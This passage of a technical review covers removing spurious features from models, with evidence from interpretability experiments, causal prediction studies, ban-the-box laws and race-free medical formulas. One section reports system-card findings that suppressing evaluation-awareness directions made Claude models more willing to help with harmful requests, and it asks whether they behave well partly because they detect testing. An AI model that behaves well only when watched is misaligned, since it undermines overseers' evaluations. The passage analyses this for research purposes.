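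On insecure code, GRASP removed all the misalignment and kept 98% of the task performance of ordinary fine-tuning. On bad medical advice, it reduced misalignment about fivefold. The best competing method achieved the same reduction, but task performance collapsed. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues expect this kind of loss when a method deletes something the model needs.

The evidence on gradients is mixed, though. In the experiment on persona directions, applying the projection to the gradients instead of the activations had no effect. The choice of directions may matter a great deal, and neither result shows how to choose them for a new dataset.

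In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) ablated features while fine-tuning models to predict from a hospital's discharge notes whether a patient would die within 30 days. A language model labelled SAE features as clinically relevant or as artefacts, such as templates, separators and standard phrases. Mu and Chen then subtracted every artefact feature during training, however small its effect seemed. The resulting models predicted deaths better than the same models did after ordinary fine-tuning.

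Subtracting only the labelled features leaves everything else in the activations intact, including whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. This protects clinical information, but it also keeps any artefacts that the autoencoder missed. The labels could also be wrong, because a formatting artefact can be evidence about the patient. This would happen if doctors used a certain template mainly for very ill patients. Removing the template's feature would then reduce accuracy unless the rest of the note conveyed the same information.

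### Suppressed features in system cards

Developers have also reported cases where suppressing an internal feature made a model behave worse. These cases appear in system cards, the reports on capabilities and safety that companies publish with new models. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes the company's first use of mechanistic interpretability tools to assess a model for such a report. One question was whether the model behaved well partly because it recognised it was being tested.

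Most overseers would call a model's recognition of tests spurious, since the model should act the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Hua recounts in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that features related to evaluations became more active over the later stages of a model's training. Anthropic's researchers found that they could make the model mention being tested less often by steering it (adding or subtracting a direction in its activations). Steering against these features sometimes increased the rate of misaligned responses.

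Anthropic reported a similar result for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the model's system card, reports that suppressing directions linked to awareness of tests and monitoring made the model more willing to help people with harmful requests and to follow harmful instructions from developers, but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* also reports the increased cooperation with misuse.

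These results have at least two explanations. The model may behave well partly because it detects signs of being observed, in which case the suppression revealed an existing problem. Alternatively, the suppressed directions may help the model recognize suspicious requests, so that removing them damaged a legitimate safeguard. The limited effect on deception and power-seeking fits the second explanation somewhat better, because a model that behaved well only when observed might be expected to show more of both. An example in *Evaluation Awareness* also fits the second explanation better. A user tried to manipulate the model into helping with a darknet marketplace, and the model refused. A tool that translates activations into words produced descriptions of both a safety evaluation and "escalating user manipulation". If the model represents tests and manipulation along overlapping directions,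 suppressing its recognition of tests would also weaken its recognition of manipulation.

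## How well people judge which features are irrelevant

An overseer who deletes a feature has judged what it represents and whether that should influence the answer. Under the causal theory of adjustment, the overseer must also judge where the feature sits in the causal diagram. A label such as "female-associated language" isn't enough to determine this, because it would be the same whether gender had influenced people's choice of profession or someone had assembled the dataset from male professors and female nurses. The label also doesn't show whether the feature offsets an error elsewhere in the model, as employer prestige did in the earlier example.

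### People's choices compared with automatic ones

The most favourable evidence on human judgement comes from the SHIFT experiment, in which Marks and colleagues ablated the features they had judged irrelevant to profession. For comparison, they used balanced data, which SHIFT doesn't need, to automatically find the features that contributed most to predicting gender, and ablated the same number of those.

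| Classifier | Who chose the features | Accuracy on profession | Matches gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | People | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Pythia | Program | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Gemma | People | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| Gemma | Program | 80.8% | 53.7% | 56.7% |

Marks and colleagues conclude that people chose the best or nearly the best features to remove. But the comparison is a weak test of judgement, because the people and the program chose from the same short list of influential features. Each picked most of the list, so their choices could differ by at most 12 features on Pythia and 3 on Gemma. The program's result also isn't an upper limit, because the program ranked features by their effect on predicting gender, and some of those features may also have helped to recognise professions.

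The human judges also had an advantage, because they had built the dataset and so knew that gender was the unwanted cue. The experiment therefore didn't test whether people can find a cue they don't already know about.

### Finding a cue that nobody has mentioned

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, though with image classifiers and older kinds of explanation. They trained models on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding an artificial cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the images of one class. They selected models that clearly relied on the cue and compared them with models that clearly didn't.

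Some explanations highlighted the parts of an image that influenced the answer, some measured the influence of a concept the user had named, and some listed the most influential training images. When the researchers knew the cue and looked for it, the first two types could reveal the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blur. When they examined only images without the cue, as someone unaware of it might, no method could reliably distinguish models that used the cue from models that didn't. The highlighting methods also gave false positives, highlighting the cue in models that didn't use it.

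The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. They warned only one of two groups about possible spurious cues. None of the explanations helped the unwarned group detect that a model relied on a spurious cue. In the warned group, only the concept-based explanations helped, and only for visible cues.

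SHIFT may do better because it shows people the features that influenced the classifier, so they don't have to think of a concept to test. A person who saw several features for hospital tags might become suspicious without being warned. However, the study shows that people can miss a cue even when they are shown an explanation. Testing whether features solve this problem would require a blinded version of the SHIFT test.

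### Agreement about what features represent

Several recent studies have had more than one judge assess the same SAE features. Many report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the judges agree and $p_e$ is the share expected if each judge gave the same mix of answers at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

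People who look at the same evidence mostly agree on simple questions. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers rated the plausibility of written interpretations of 40 features. For 92.5% of the features, they agreed on whether the interpretation was good enough (kappa 0.83). They agreed on only 70% when they labeled the relation between what activates a feature and what it does to the output (kappa 0.58). In *Many Are My Names* (2026), two annotators judged whether steering a feature had changed a model's text, and agreed on 93% of 191 samples (kappa 0.85).

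Language models also judge such questions well. In *C²R* (2026), three people predicted when 30 features would be active, and 97.3% of their predictions matched a language model's. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two language models rated the coherence of 75 features, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.74. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.83 between a language model and an automatic test of whether features were meaningful. Agreement is probably lower for features in general, because the comparison used only features that passed all three parts of the test or failed all three.

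Agreement was much lower in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), where the judges selected features for steering high-level properties of a model's text. A language model and a panel of three psychologists each judged which of 723 candidate features were valid. The language model kept 286 and the psychologists 138, with 103 in common. The paper emphasises that the language model kept about 75% of the features the psychologists accepted, but the psychologists rejected 64% of the features it kept. By these counts, the two agreed on about 70% of the candidates, with a kappa of only 0.31.

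These figures concern what a feature represents or does, so they don't show whether people would agree that it is irrelevant to a task. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that labels may vary between annotators and between tasks. In *Less is Enough*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge which features were relevant to a task, then generated training examples to activate the relevant features missing from their data. The share of relevant features that a dataset covered correlated at 0.95 with the performance of models trained on it, which suggests that the judgements were useful. But a mistake does little harm in this method, because wrongly judging a feature relevant leads to some useless training examples. Deleting a feature wrongly judged irrelevant may remove one the model needs.

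### Features that respond to something missing

Judges can also agree and be wrong, because they usually see only the inputs that activate a feature most. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) studies neurons for which these inputs are incomplete evidence. It defines a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an input lowers the neuron's activation. A network can build such a neuron by connecting it positively to one concept and negatively to another. The inputs that activate the neuron most will then show the first concept and give no sign of the second.

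Suppose a feature in a profession classifier is active on words about hospital wards unless the text contains "he". The texts that activate it most are all about wards, so an overseer would label it "nursing" and keep it. But the feature would make the classifier less likely to recognise male nurses.

Hesse and colleagues found that neurons that respond to the absence of a feature are common in image classifiers. For each channel in the last layer of a network called VGG19, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. The average activation fell from 2.98 to 2.68 with random patches, and to 0.94 with patches chosen because they activated the channel least. The chosen patches often showed closely related classes. For example, a channel for one dog breed might respond both to that breed's features and to the absence of a similar breed's features.

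They also showed that this can undermine attempts to remove a spurious cue. They trained classifiers on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a colourful patch beside it and no malignant lesion did. A standard correction penalises the model during training if the patch influences its score for "benign". The researchers' version also penalises any influence on the score for "malignant".

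| Training | Benign, no patch | Malignant, with patch | Malignant, no patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 4% | 0% | 99% |
| Penalty on the "benign" score | 66% | 17% | 88% |
| Penalty on both scores | 74% | 43% | 88% |

With the standard correction, the model relied less on the patch to recognise benign lesions, but a missing patch still made it more likely to predict cancer. The second penalty reduced this problem. On images without patches, the resulting model was as accurate as one trained on unbiased data (81%). But it misclassified more than half of the malignant lesions with patches, so it probably still relied on the patches to some extent.

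These experiments used image models, and Hesse and colleagues leave language models to future work. But the mechanism is not specific to images, and SHIFT also relies on the inputs that activate each feature most.

### Choosing predictors by their causal role

Even an overseer who understands every feature has to decide which ones to keep. One plausible rule is to keep only the causes of the outcome, because causal relationships should be more stable than other correlations. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this rule on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The data were tables with columns such as age and occupation, so most features had a clear meaning and the test was mainly about choosing between them.

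Nastl and Hardt consulted published research, government sources and a medical practitioner to sort the features. They called a feature causal if it almost certainly affected the outcome and the reverse was hard to argue. A wider "arguably causal" set added features whose effect was plausible but uncertain, or which the outcome might also affect. For predicting diabetes, they classed education as causal, obesity as arguably causal, and heart disease as anti-causal, because diabetes raises the risk of heart disease. They trained many kinds of model on each set in some domains and tested them in another. For example, they trained income models on other parts of the United States and tested them on New England.

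Models with all the features had the best accuracy in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error, in both the familiar domains and the new one. In seven tasks, models with only the causal features did little more than predict the most common answer. Using only causal features also didn't help accuracy hold up in the new domain, and in seven tasks it fell significantly more than with all the features. In the five tasks with anti-causal features, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain.

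Nastl and Hardt checked whether mistakes in their sorting could explain the result. They removed or added single features and tried 500 random subsets of features in each of 14 tasks. The only clear exceptions were in predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly, where models did better in the new domain without the column for the skill being tested. That column was the only feature worth dropping, but a rule of keeping causal features would have kept it, because the skill is one of the clearest causes in the study.

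Most of the loss in accuracy seems to have come from the strict selection, which dropped every feature whose causal role was uncertain. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) looked for an explanation of these findings, and their later conference slides compare the same kinds of feature sets. With XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, they report an accuracy in new domains of 69.9% for causal features, 76.7% for arguably causal features and 77.0% for all features. With three of the five methods on the slides, the arguably causal set did slightly better than the full set. Dropping only the features that were implausible as causes therefore lowered accuracy little on average.

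### Why using every feature worked better

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that Nastl and Hardt's study doesn't show causal predictors to be worse in general. In the three datasets with the largest gaps in accuracy, they found that many features labelled causal, such as race and place of birth in the income task, had some of the least stable relationships with the outcome, while many non-causal features were stable. They infer that some labels were wrong or that hidden variables confounded the relationships. Nastl and Hardt had said that their results don't contradict the theory, but that its assumptions rarely hold in data like theirs.

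Machlanski and colleagues also simulated an outcome

$$y = ax + s\,(b \cdot r) + \text{noise},$$

where x is the causal feature, r contains the non-causal ones, and s is 1 in training. Using all the features worked better if s was still 1 in the test data, and using x alone worked better if s had changed to −1. A short calculation, which isn't in the paper, gives the point between them where the advantage switches. Suppose all the features are uncorrelated and have unit variance. Beyond the noise, the full model then has an error of $(1-s)^2\,|b|^2$, and the causal model has an error of $s^2\,|b|^2$. The full model is better as long as s is above 1/2, so dropping the unstable features pays off only if their relationship with the outcome loses more than half its strength.

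This helps reconcile Nastl and Hardt's results with SHIFT. In the SHIFT experiment, gender predicted profession perfectly in training and not at all in the test, while the relationship between most non-causal features in the tables and the outcome seems to have changed much less. An overseer who deletes a feature to improve accuracy on new data is therefore also predicting how much its relationship with the outcome will change. Nastl and Hardt measured only accuracy, but someone who deletes a feature for fairness may accept lower accuracy.

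Reddy and colleagues attribute the success of non-causal features to hidden confounding. If a hidden variable affects both the causal features and the outcome, a feature with no effect on the outcome can still be a proxy for the hidden variable, and including it partly controls for the confounding. In one of their simulations, the outcome rose with a feature within every environment, but a regression on that feature alone gave a negative slope. Adding a proxy for the hidden variable improved predictions in new environments. So an overseer can correctly judge that a feature doesn't affect the outcome and still make the model worse by removing it.

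Causal knowledge can still help if there are some labelled data from the new domain. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) consider an analyst who knows enough about the causal diagram to propose several sets of features that might stay reliable, but not enough to choose between them. They prove for linear regression that a few labelled examples can identify the best set if the candidates' errors on the new domain differ clearly, as they tend to after a large shift. The number of examples needed is inversely proportional to that difference, and no method can choose reliably with fewer.

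## Evidence from decision systems that stopped using a variable

Nastl and Hardt tested their feature choices on stored data. Legislators and medical societies sometimes decide that a variable should not influence a real decision and stop people or formulas from using it. Researchers can then measure what changed. In these cases, the variable was an input, such as a question on a form, rather than a feature inside a network. Most of the removals resemble dropping, because employers could change how they used the remaining information and formulas could be adjusted in the same way.

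### Hiding criminal records from employers

"Ban the box" laws in the United States stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. Employers can still check later, for instance after the first interview in New Jersey or after a conditional job offer in New York City. Supporters wanted employers to consider applicants with records. Many also expected the laws to help Black men, who are more likely to have a record.

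In 2015, New Jersey and New York City began barring employers from asking about criminal records on job applications. For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) sent employers there about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men, before and after the laws took effect. The applicants had distinctly Black or distinctly white names, and the researchers randomly varied whether they had a felony conviction. At employers that had to remove the question, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the ban. The ban increased this gap to 43%.

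An earlier version of the study, Agan and Starr's *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (2016), gives the raw callback rates at these employers.

| Applicants | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Before the ban, no conviction | 13.8% | 12.7% |
| Before the ban, conviction | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| After the ban, all | 15.0% | 11% |

Black applicants with a conviction did better than before, and those without one did worse. White applicants did better with or without a conviction. Over the same months, the gap between white and Black applicants at employers that the laws didn't affect shrank from 2.7 to 2.2 percentage points, so a general rise in discrimination doesn't explain the change.

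Agan and Starr think that employers who could no longer see criminal records used race to guess who had one. This resembles omitted-variable bias, where dropping a feature shifts its weight onto correlated features. But the employers seem to have put too much weight on race. About 25% of Black Americans and 6% of other Americans have a felony conviction. If employers had guessed from these rates and otherwise behaved as before, callback rates would have been 13.5% for white applicants and 11.6% for Black applicants, a gap of 1.9 percentage points. The actual gap was 4 points. National rates are a crude guide to young men applying for entry-level jobs, but the result fits Agan and Starr's view that employers overestimated the racial difference in convictions. A regression refitted to representative data would still put some weight on race, but only as much as the real correlation supported.

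In this setting the criminal record was plausibly a mediator between race and callbacks, since race is related to who acquires a record and employers act on the record. The employers' response to records is well supported, because Agan and Starr assigned convictions at random. The claim that race then became a proxy for the record is an inference from the pattern of callbacks. The estimate behind that claim is only just statistically significant, with p-values mostly around 0.04, and the data didn't go back far enough to show whether the affected and unaffected employers had followed similar trends.

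### Whether fewer callbacks meant fewer jobs

The experiment used fictitious applicants, who can't be hired, so it couldn't measure effects on employment. Doleac and Hansen (2020), in *The Unintended Consequences of “Ban the Box”*, compared places that adopted bans at different times, using the Current Population Survey, a monthly household survey. After a ban, employment among Black men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree fell by 3.4 percentage points, or 5.1%.

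The effect was larger when national unemployment was high and smaller where more of the population was Black. Both patterns fit the proxy explanation, because employers can more easily avoid a whole group when they have many other applicants. Doleac and Hansen also point to a case where employers gained information. Wozniak (2015) found that Black employment rose by 7–30% when employers required drug tests, which let applicants prove that they didn't use drugs.

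Later studies cast doubt on the employment result. Burton and Wasser (2025), in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, corrected mistakes in how the original study had coded the laws. The estimate from the Current Population Survey barely changed, but they detected no effect in the American Community Survey. Doleac and Hansen had distrusted that survey because its employment questions changed in 2008. Burton and Wasser note, however, that its much larger sample should make an effect of this size easier to detect.

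Kaestner and Wang (2024), in *Ban-the-Box Laws*, extended the analysis to 2019, by which time many more laws covered private employers. They also found that employment among young Black men fell by three to four percentage points up to 2014. It then rose by two points, and there was no significant effect over the whole period. Laws that covered only state government jobs accounted for the early fall. They consider an effect that large implausible and suspect it is spurious. They add that enforcement is weak. In the Minneapolis–St Paul area, 21% of businesses still had the question on their forms in 2016, despite the law.

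Researchers also disagree about whether the bans help people with records. *Ban-the-Box Measures Help High-Crime Neighborhoods* (Shoag and Veuger, 2021) found that employment rose by up to 4% among residents of high-crime neighbourhoods, though living in one is only a rough indicator of having a record. A national study by Craigie found gains in public-sector jobs and no sign of racial stereotyping in that sector. Craigie told the Collateral Consequences Resource Center (*New national study finds ban-the-box policies generally effective*) that the evidence is mixed once private employers are included.

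Weiss, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *Do ban-the-box policies increase the hiring of applicants with criminal records?*, summarise two less favourable studies, one of which found slightly lower earnings in Massachusetts and the other no effect on employment in Seattle. They also used internal data from a Texas medical centre that voluntarily removed the question about criminal records in 2014. Applicants with criminal records were about as likely to receive a conditional offer after the change as before. Weiss and colleagues suggest that hiring managers began to rely more on traits that correlate with a record, possibly aspects of personality. This explanation is a guess, because they had no data on race and no comparison group.

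The wider racial gap in callbacks is therefore better supported than any loss of jobs. Neither finding settles whether the laws are right. Someone may think people who have served a sentence deserve to be considered before an employer learns of it, even if the policy has side effects. US law also forbids employers to judge applicants by racial averages, even accurate ones, so the harm to Black applicants without records came from employers breaking the law. That matters for assigning blame, but legislators choosing a policy still have to anticipate how employers will respond.

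### Cancer models without race

Many medical formulas use a patient's race, and doctors, hospitals and lawmakers have called for removing it. One objection is that individuals shouldn't be judged by a group's average. Another is that including race makes a social category look like a biological cause. Researchers have tested how removing race affects predictions by fitting the same model with and without it.

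Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, did this with the records of 4,230 patients who had surgery. The model predicts whether the cancer will return within three years, to help doctors decide how closely to monitor each patient. In the table, a missed recurrence is one in a patient whose predicted risk was below 5%, and a false alarm is a predicted risk above 5% for a patient whose cancer didn't return.

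| Patients | Missed recurrences, with race | Missed recurrences, without race | False alarms, with race | False alarms, without race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.9% | 3.1% | 64.1% | 69.1% |
| Black | 7.0% | 8.3% | 74.9% | 65.0% |
| Hispanic | 9.2% | 12.0% | 75.7% | 70.0% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 1.6% | 10.0% | 81.9% | 64.4% |

Cancer returned less often in white patients than in the other groups. Without race, the model moved everyone's predicted risk towards a shared average, so it missed more recurrences in each minority group and fewer among white patients. It also raised fewer false alarms in each minority group and more among white patients. Khor and colleagues chose the low threshold because missing a recurrence does far more harm than an unnecessary test. They conclude that including race made the model fairer on several measures, such as how evenly missed recurrences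 were spread across groups and how closely predicted risks matched actual ones in each group.

Their evidence is more mixed than that conclusion suggests. On a score that weighs missed recurrences against false alarms, the model did slightly better without race for Black and white patients, but better with race for the other two groups. The numbers are also small. About 120 Hispanic patients had a recurrence within three years, so the difference between 9.2% and 12.0% is three or four people.

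*Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model* (Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study with data on 931,186 women, found a clearer loss after removing race from a model that guides how often women have mammograms. Among women screened every year, the number of advanced cancers predicted without race was 61% of the actual number for Black women and 128% for Asian women. With race, it was 100% for both. Among Black women who went on to develop advanced cancer, the share the model had rated at intermediate or high risk fell from 75.3% with race to 47.5% without it.

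The problem hardly affected overall accuracy. The chance that the model ranked a random woman with advanced cancer above a random woman without it fell only from 0.682 to 0.677. An overseer who checked only that number would have concluded that race was almost irrelevant. Removing race also had a benefit, because the model flagged fewer Black women who didn't develop advanced cancer.

In both models, race is probably a proxy for unmeasured causes, such as access to care and living conditions. Khor and colleagues attribute the differences in recurrence to structural racism. This explanation is reasonable, but neither comparison tested it. If it is right, measuring those causes could make race unnecessary. They note that researchers have replaced race with other factors in some clinical models without losing accuracy for any group.

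### Race as a guide to data quality

Race can also indicate how reliable another variable is. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) studied family history of colorectal cancer in 77,836 adults from the south-eastern United States. Black participants had higher cancer rates than white participants, but fewer of them reported a family history (5.9% compared with 8.4%) and more said they didn't know (7.2% compared with 4.4%).

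A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% for white participants and had no detectable effect for Black participants. A model without race has to give family history the same weight for everyone, so the weight was a compromise that was wrong for both groups, and the model underestimated Black participants' risk. The model with race used a separate weight for each group. Including race raised Black participants' share of the half of the sample with the highest predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%, but improved the model's ranking of Black participants by risk only from 0.608 to 0.611.

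Zink and colleagues argue that race was a proxy for an unmeasured variable, how completely each person's family history had been recorded. They acknowledge that other omitted variables could contribute to the pattern, but it persisted when they controlled for education, income and insurance.

A rough calculation, which isn't in the paper, suggests that incomplete reporting can't be the whole explanation. Suppose that 8.4% of Black participants really had a family history, that it raised their risk by 74%, and that only 5.9% reported it. Those who didn't report it would be a small part of the group with no recorded history and would raise that group's average risk by only about 2%, so a reported history would still appear to raise risk by about 71%. For the effect to disappear, there would have to be many false reports or a real difference between the two groups in how family history relates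 to cancer. The separate weights improve the predictions whatever the cause, but it is less certain that poor data quality explains why they are needed.

### The kidney equation

The best-known removal of race from a medical formula concerns kidney function. Doctors usually use the level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood. According to *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI*, two widely used equations raised the estimate for Black patients by 21.2% and 15.9%.

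The justification for including race in kidney function equations was weak. Black Americans have higher creatinine on average, and researchers conjectured that this was because they have more muscle, according to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (2025). *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* reports that in the study behind the older equation, staff assigned each patient's race without explicit criteria, probably by skin colour. The race adjustment also made Black patients' kidneys look healthier by raising the estimate, which could delay a diagnosis or a place on the transplant list.

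In 2021 a task force of two US kidney organisations recommended that all laboratories switch to a new equation that does not include race. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* lists the task force's criteria, which included the consequences for care and patients' interests as well as accuracy.

The switch also illustrates the difference between ablating and dropping a variable. Laboratories could have kept the old equation and left out the race term for everyone. *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* explains that this approach underestimates kidney function more among Black adults, because the other coefficients were fitted with race included. The 2021 equation has new coefficients for creatinine, age and sex. Refitting divided the error between the groups instead of leaving it all with Black patients. The new equation slightly underestimates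 kidney function in Black people and slightly overestimates it in others, according to the review *CYSTATIN C*.

Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, opposed the change, arguing that the old equations led to the same treatment for Black and non-Black patients with the same directly measured kidney function. Williams also cites a projection that the new equation would remove a diagnosis of kidney disease from 5.51 million non-Black adults. One can accept this serious statistical objection and still object on ethical grounds to a laboratory having to sort patients by race to interpret a blood test, but the ethical objection doesn't make the new equation more accurate.

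Removing race from kidney function estimates has more defenders than removing it from cancer models, partly because the error runs in a different direction. Without race, the estimates make Black patients' kidneys look less healthy, so these patients may receive treatment sooner. In cancer models, the same change makes Black patients look less likely to have cancer, so they may receive less screening.

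Race was most likely a proxy here for whatever raises creatinine apart from poor kidney function. The evidence for this is better than in the cancer models, because estimates based on cystatin C don't depend on race. *GFR Evaluation Among Patients with Cancer* (2026) reports that equations that combine cystatin C with creatinine and omit race are more accurate and leave smaller differences between Black and non-Black people. The muscle explanation remains a conjecture. Cystatin C tests are more expensive and less widely available, so many laboratories still have to choose between two imperfect creatinine equations.

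Since July 2022, US transplant centres have had to recalculate how long Black patients have been waiting for a kidney, using an equation for kidney function that omits race. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (2026) followed 274 eligible patients at one centre. Of these, 109 received an average of 2.7 years of extra waiting time, which moves them closer to a transplant. Another 104 couldn't benefit because the laboratory records needed for the recalculation weren't available.

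## Checks for a planned removal and alternatives to deletion

Checking overall accuracy after a removal isn't enough, as the breast cancer model without race showed. An overseer could run the checks below in order. Some come from published work and others follow from the regression examples above, but the sequence is not an established protocol.

### Before the removal

The first step is to draw a causal diagram showing why the feature and the label correlate in the data. Ablating or erasing the feature is risky if it is a mediator of the wanted signal or a common effect, as employer prestige was, while dropping it is risky if it is a confounder.

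Drawing a diagram requires knowledge of how the data arose, but no data. Several diagrams are usually plausible. Drawing two or three of them helps, because the uncertainty does little harm if they all favour the same removal.

The next check is whether the model's predictions vary with the unwanted cue, both overall and among examples with the same label. By Veitch and colleagues' theorem, an invariant classifier's predictions should be independent of the cue among examples with the same label if the label shaped the text. They should be independent of the cue overall if the text determined the label and a common cause links the label to the cue.

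This test requires labels for both the cue and the answer. If the diagram is right, failing the test shows that the model is not invariant to the cue, but passing does not prove that it is. Veitch and colleagues warn that predictions can be independent of a cue that affects them, for example if the diagram omits a common cause of the cue and the text. The erased ratings model penalizes self-assurance even though its predictions are uncorrelated with self-assurance. It would be such a case if experience and self-assurance had a common cause.

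### Comparing the three removals

Dropping, ablating and erasing a feature can produce different models, and the differences are informative. Take a linear model with a weight of 1 on a wanted feature A and some weight on an unwanted feature S, both with mean zero and variance one. The regression algebra gives these predictions:

| Weight on S | Correlation of A and S | S dropped, model refitted | S ablated | S erased, model refitted |
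|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | $A$ | $A$ | $A$ |
| 0 | 0.6 | $A$ | $A$ | $A - 0.6S$ |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | $1.3A$ | $A$ | $A - 0.6S$ |

If all three removals give the same result, the choice between them doesn't matter. If only erasing gives a different result, the model wasn't using the feature, and erasing would make its predictions depend on it. If all three results differ, the model was using a feature that overlaps with a wanted one, and the right choice depends on the causal diagram. The comparison can't identify the correct diagram, because a confounder and a mediator produce the same row of the table.

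Comparing predictions example by example is better than comparing accuracies, since two models can be equally accurate and make different mistakes. Ablation needs only inputs, but refitting also needs the labelled training data. For a large model, refitting just the final layer is an approximation that takes less compute. Even then, the result can differ a great deal from ablation alone, as it did in the SHIFT experiment on Gemma.

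Agreement among the removals can be misleading if the network holds a second copy of the feature's information. None of the removals will then change much, and the feature will look less important than it is.

### Whether the removal affects only its target

An ablation should change what the overseer wants to change and little else. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measures this with a ratio called ablation specificity:

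$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\text{drop in the target output}}{\text{average absolute change in the other outputs}}.$$

If ablating a feature lowers the target output by 0.30 and changes the other outputs by 0.03 on average, the specificity is 10. A value near 1 means that the ablation affected the target about as much as it affected the other outputs on average. The test requires a list of other outputs to monitor and inputs that contain the concept.

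Specificity can hide serious damage to a single output because its denominator is an average. If one of 20 other outputs changes by 0.6 and the rest don't change, the average is again 0.03 and the specificity is still 10. The overseer should therefore also check the largest side effect. Even when specificity is high, deletion can be wrong, because the feature may be a mediator that the model needs.

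A specificity of zero means either that the feature has no effect on the target or that it was never active in the test, so setting it to zero changed nothing. Bal found the second case even in a well-trained sparse autoencoder for a small artificial model. For two of the 22 features that the model represented well, an autoencoder direction matched almost perfectly, but the autoencoder feature was never active when the model's feature was present. In both cases, the model represented two features along one direction with opposite signs, and the autoencoder feature responded only to the other one. Adding the direction to the activations still changed the output strongly, so the model could use information that the ablation had left untouched. Counting how often a feature is active on relevant inputs is a quick way to catch this.

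The results on a real language model were weaker. Bal wrote prompts for 83 concepts and looked for matching features in an autoencoder for GPT-2 small. Only seven matched well enough to test, and one of those was never active. The median specificity was 1.63, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 5.34, compared with about 134 in the artificial model. Seven features from one layer are too few for a general conclusion, but the results give little reason to assume that ablating a well-labelled feature affects only the concept in its label.

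Random-feature controls test for general damage. The overseer repeats the removal with random features and compares the effects. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, did this with LEACE on BERT and measured how much erasure reduced the distance between paired sentences that differed only in one concept. In layer 11, erasing negation reduced the distance by 9.9%, while a random erasure matched for energy (roughly, how much it alters the activations) reduced it by 0.1%. Erasing entailment in layer 3 reduced the distance by only 0.1%, so that layer held little of the concept in a form LEACE could remove.

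Random features used as a control should be about as active as the features they are compared with. Most autoencoder features are inactive on any given input, so zeroing a random handful may do nothing and make any other ablation look powerful. As with amnesic probing, even a larger effect than a matched control's doesn't prove that the model used the concept.

Billa also ran 11 checks of whether each erasure affected the right tasks, and three failed. In one failed check, the task was so easy that BERT scored 96.3% before the erasure, which left little room to detect a specific effect. In another, erasing negation lowered accuracy from 59% to 45.7% at layer 6 but raised it at some other layers, and the average over the deep layers hid the drop. A removal that seems harmless on average may be harmful at the layer where the overseer plans to make it.

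### Testing the removal on a clean classifier

Kumar and colleagues recommend requiring any removal method to pass the test that INLP and adversarial removal failed. The overseer applies the planned removal to a classifier that doesn't use the unwanted concept, such as one trained only on biographies of female professors and nurses, and checks that its predictions stay the same.

The check detects damage to task features, and it should use the same features or directions as the planned removal. It needs examples of both labels for at least one value of the concept. Passing doesn't show that the removal worked, because a removal that does nothing also passes. The classifier may also still use the concept. For example, biographies of women vary in how many gendered words they contain, and if nurses' biographies contain more, the classifier can learn to use that difference.

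### After the removal

The overseer should then compare errors for every combination of label and cue. This catches harm that doesn't show up in the average, but it needs enough examples of the rare combinations. With 100 female professors in the test data and an accuracy of 85%, the margin of error is about seven percentage points. The number of groups doubles with each added yes-or-no cue.

A more direct test is to change the cue in each input and measure how much the prediction moves. This needs no labels, only a reliable way to edit the input. Swapping pronouns, for instance, leaves names and phrases such as "women's college" in place, so a small change in the prediction doesn't prove that gender no longer affects it. The overseer should repeat the test for other cues, to see whether the model now relies on them more. Alavi's results suggest changing several cues together, since the unchanged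 cues can outweigh a single changed one.

Training a new probe is a less useful check, because even after a perfect removal the probe can predict gender from profession. Kumar and colleagues point out that even if the probe predicts gender no better than profession alone would allow, the removal may have left the concept's own features in place.

They propose a spuriousness score instead. It uses minority examples, in which the usual association between cue and label is reversed:

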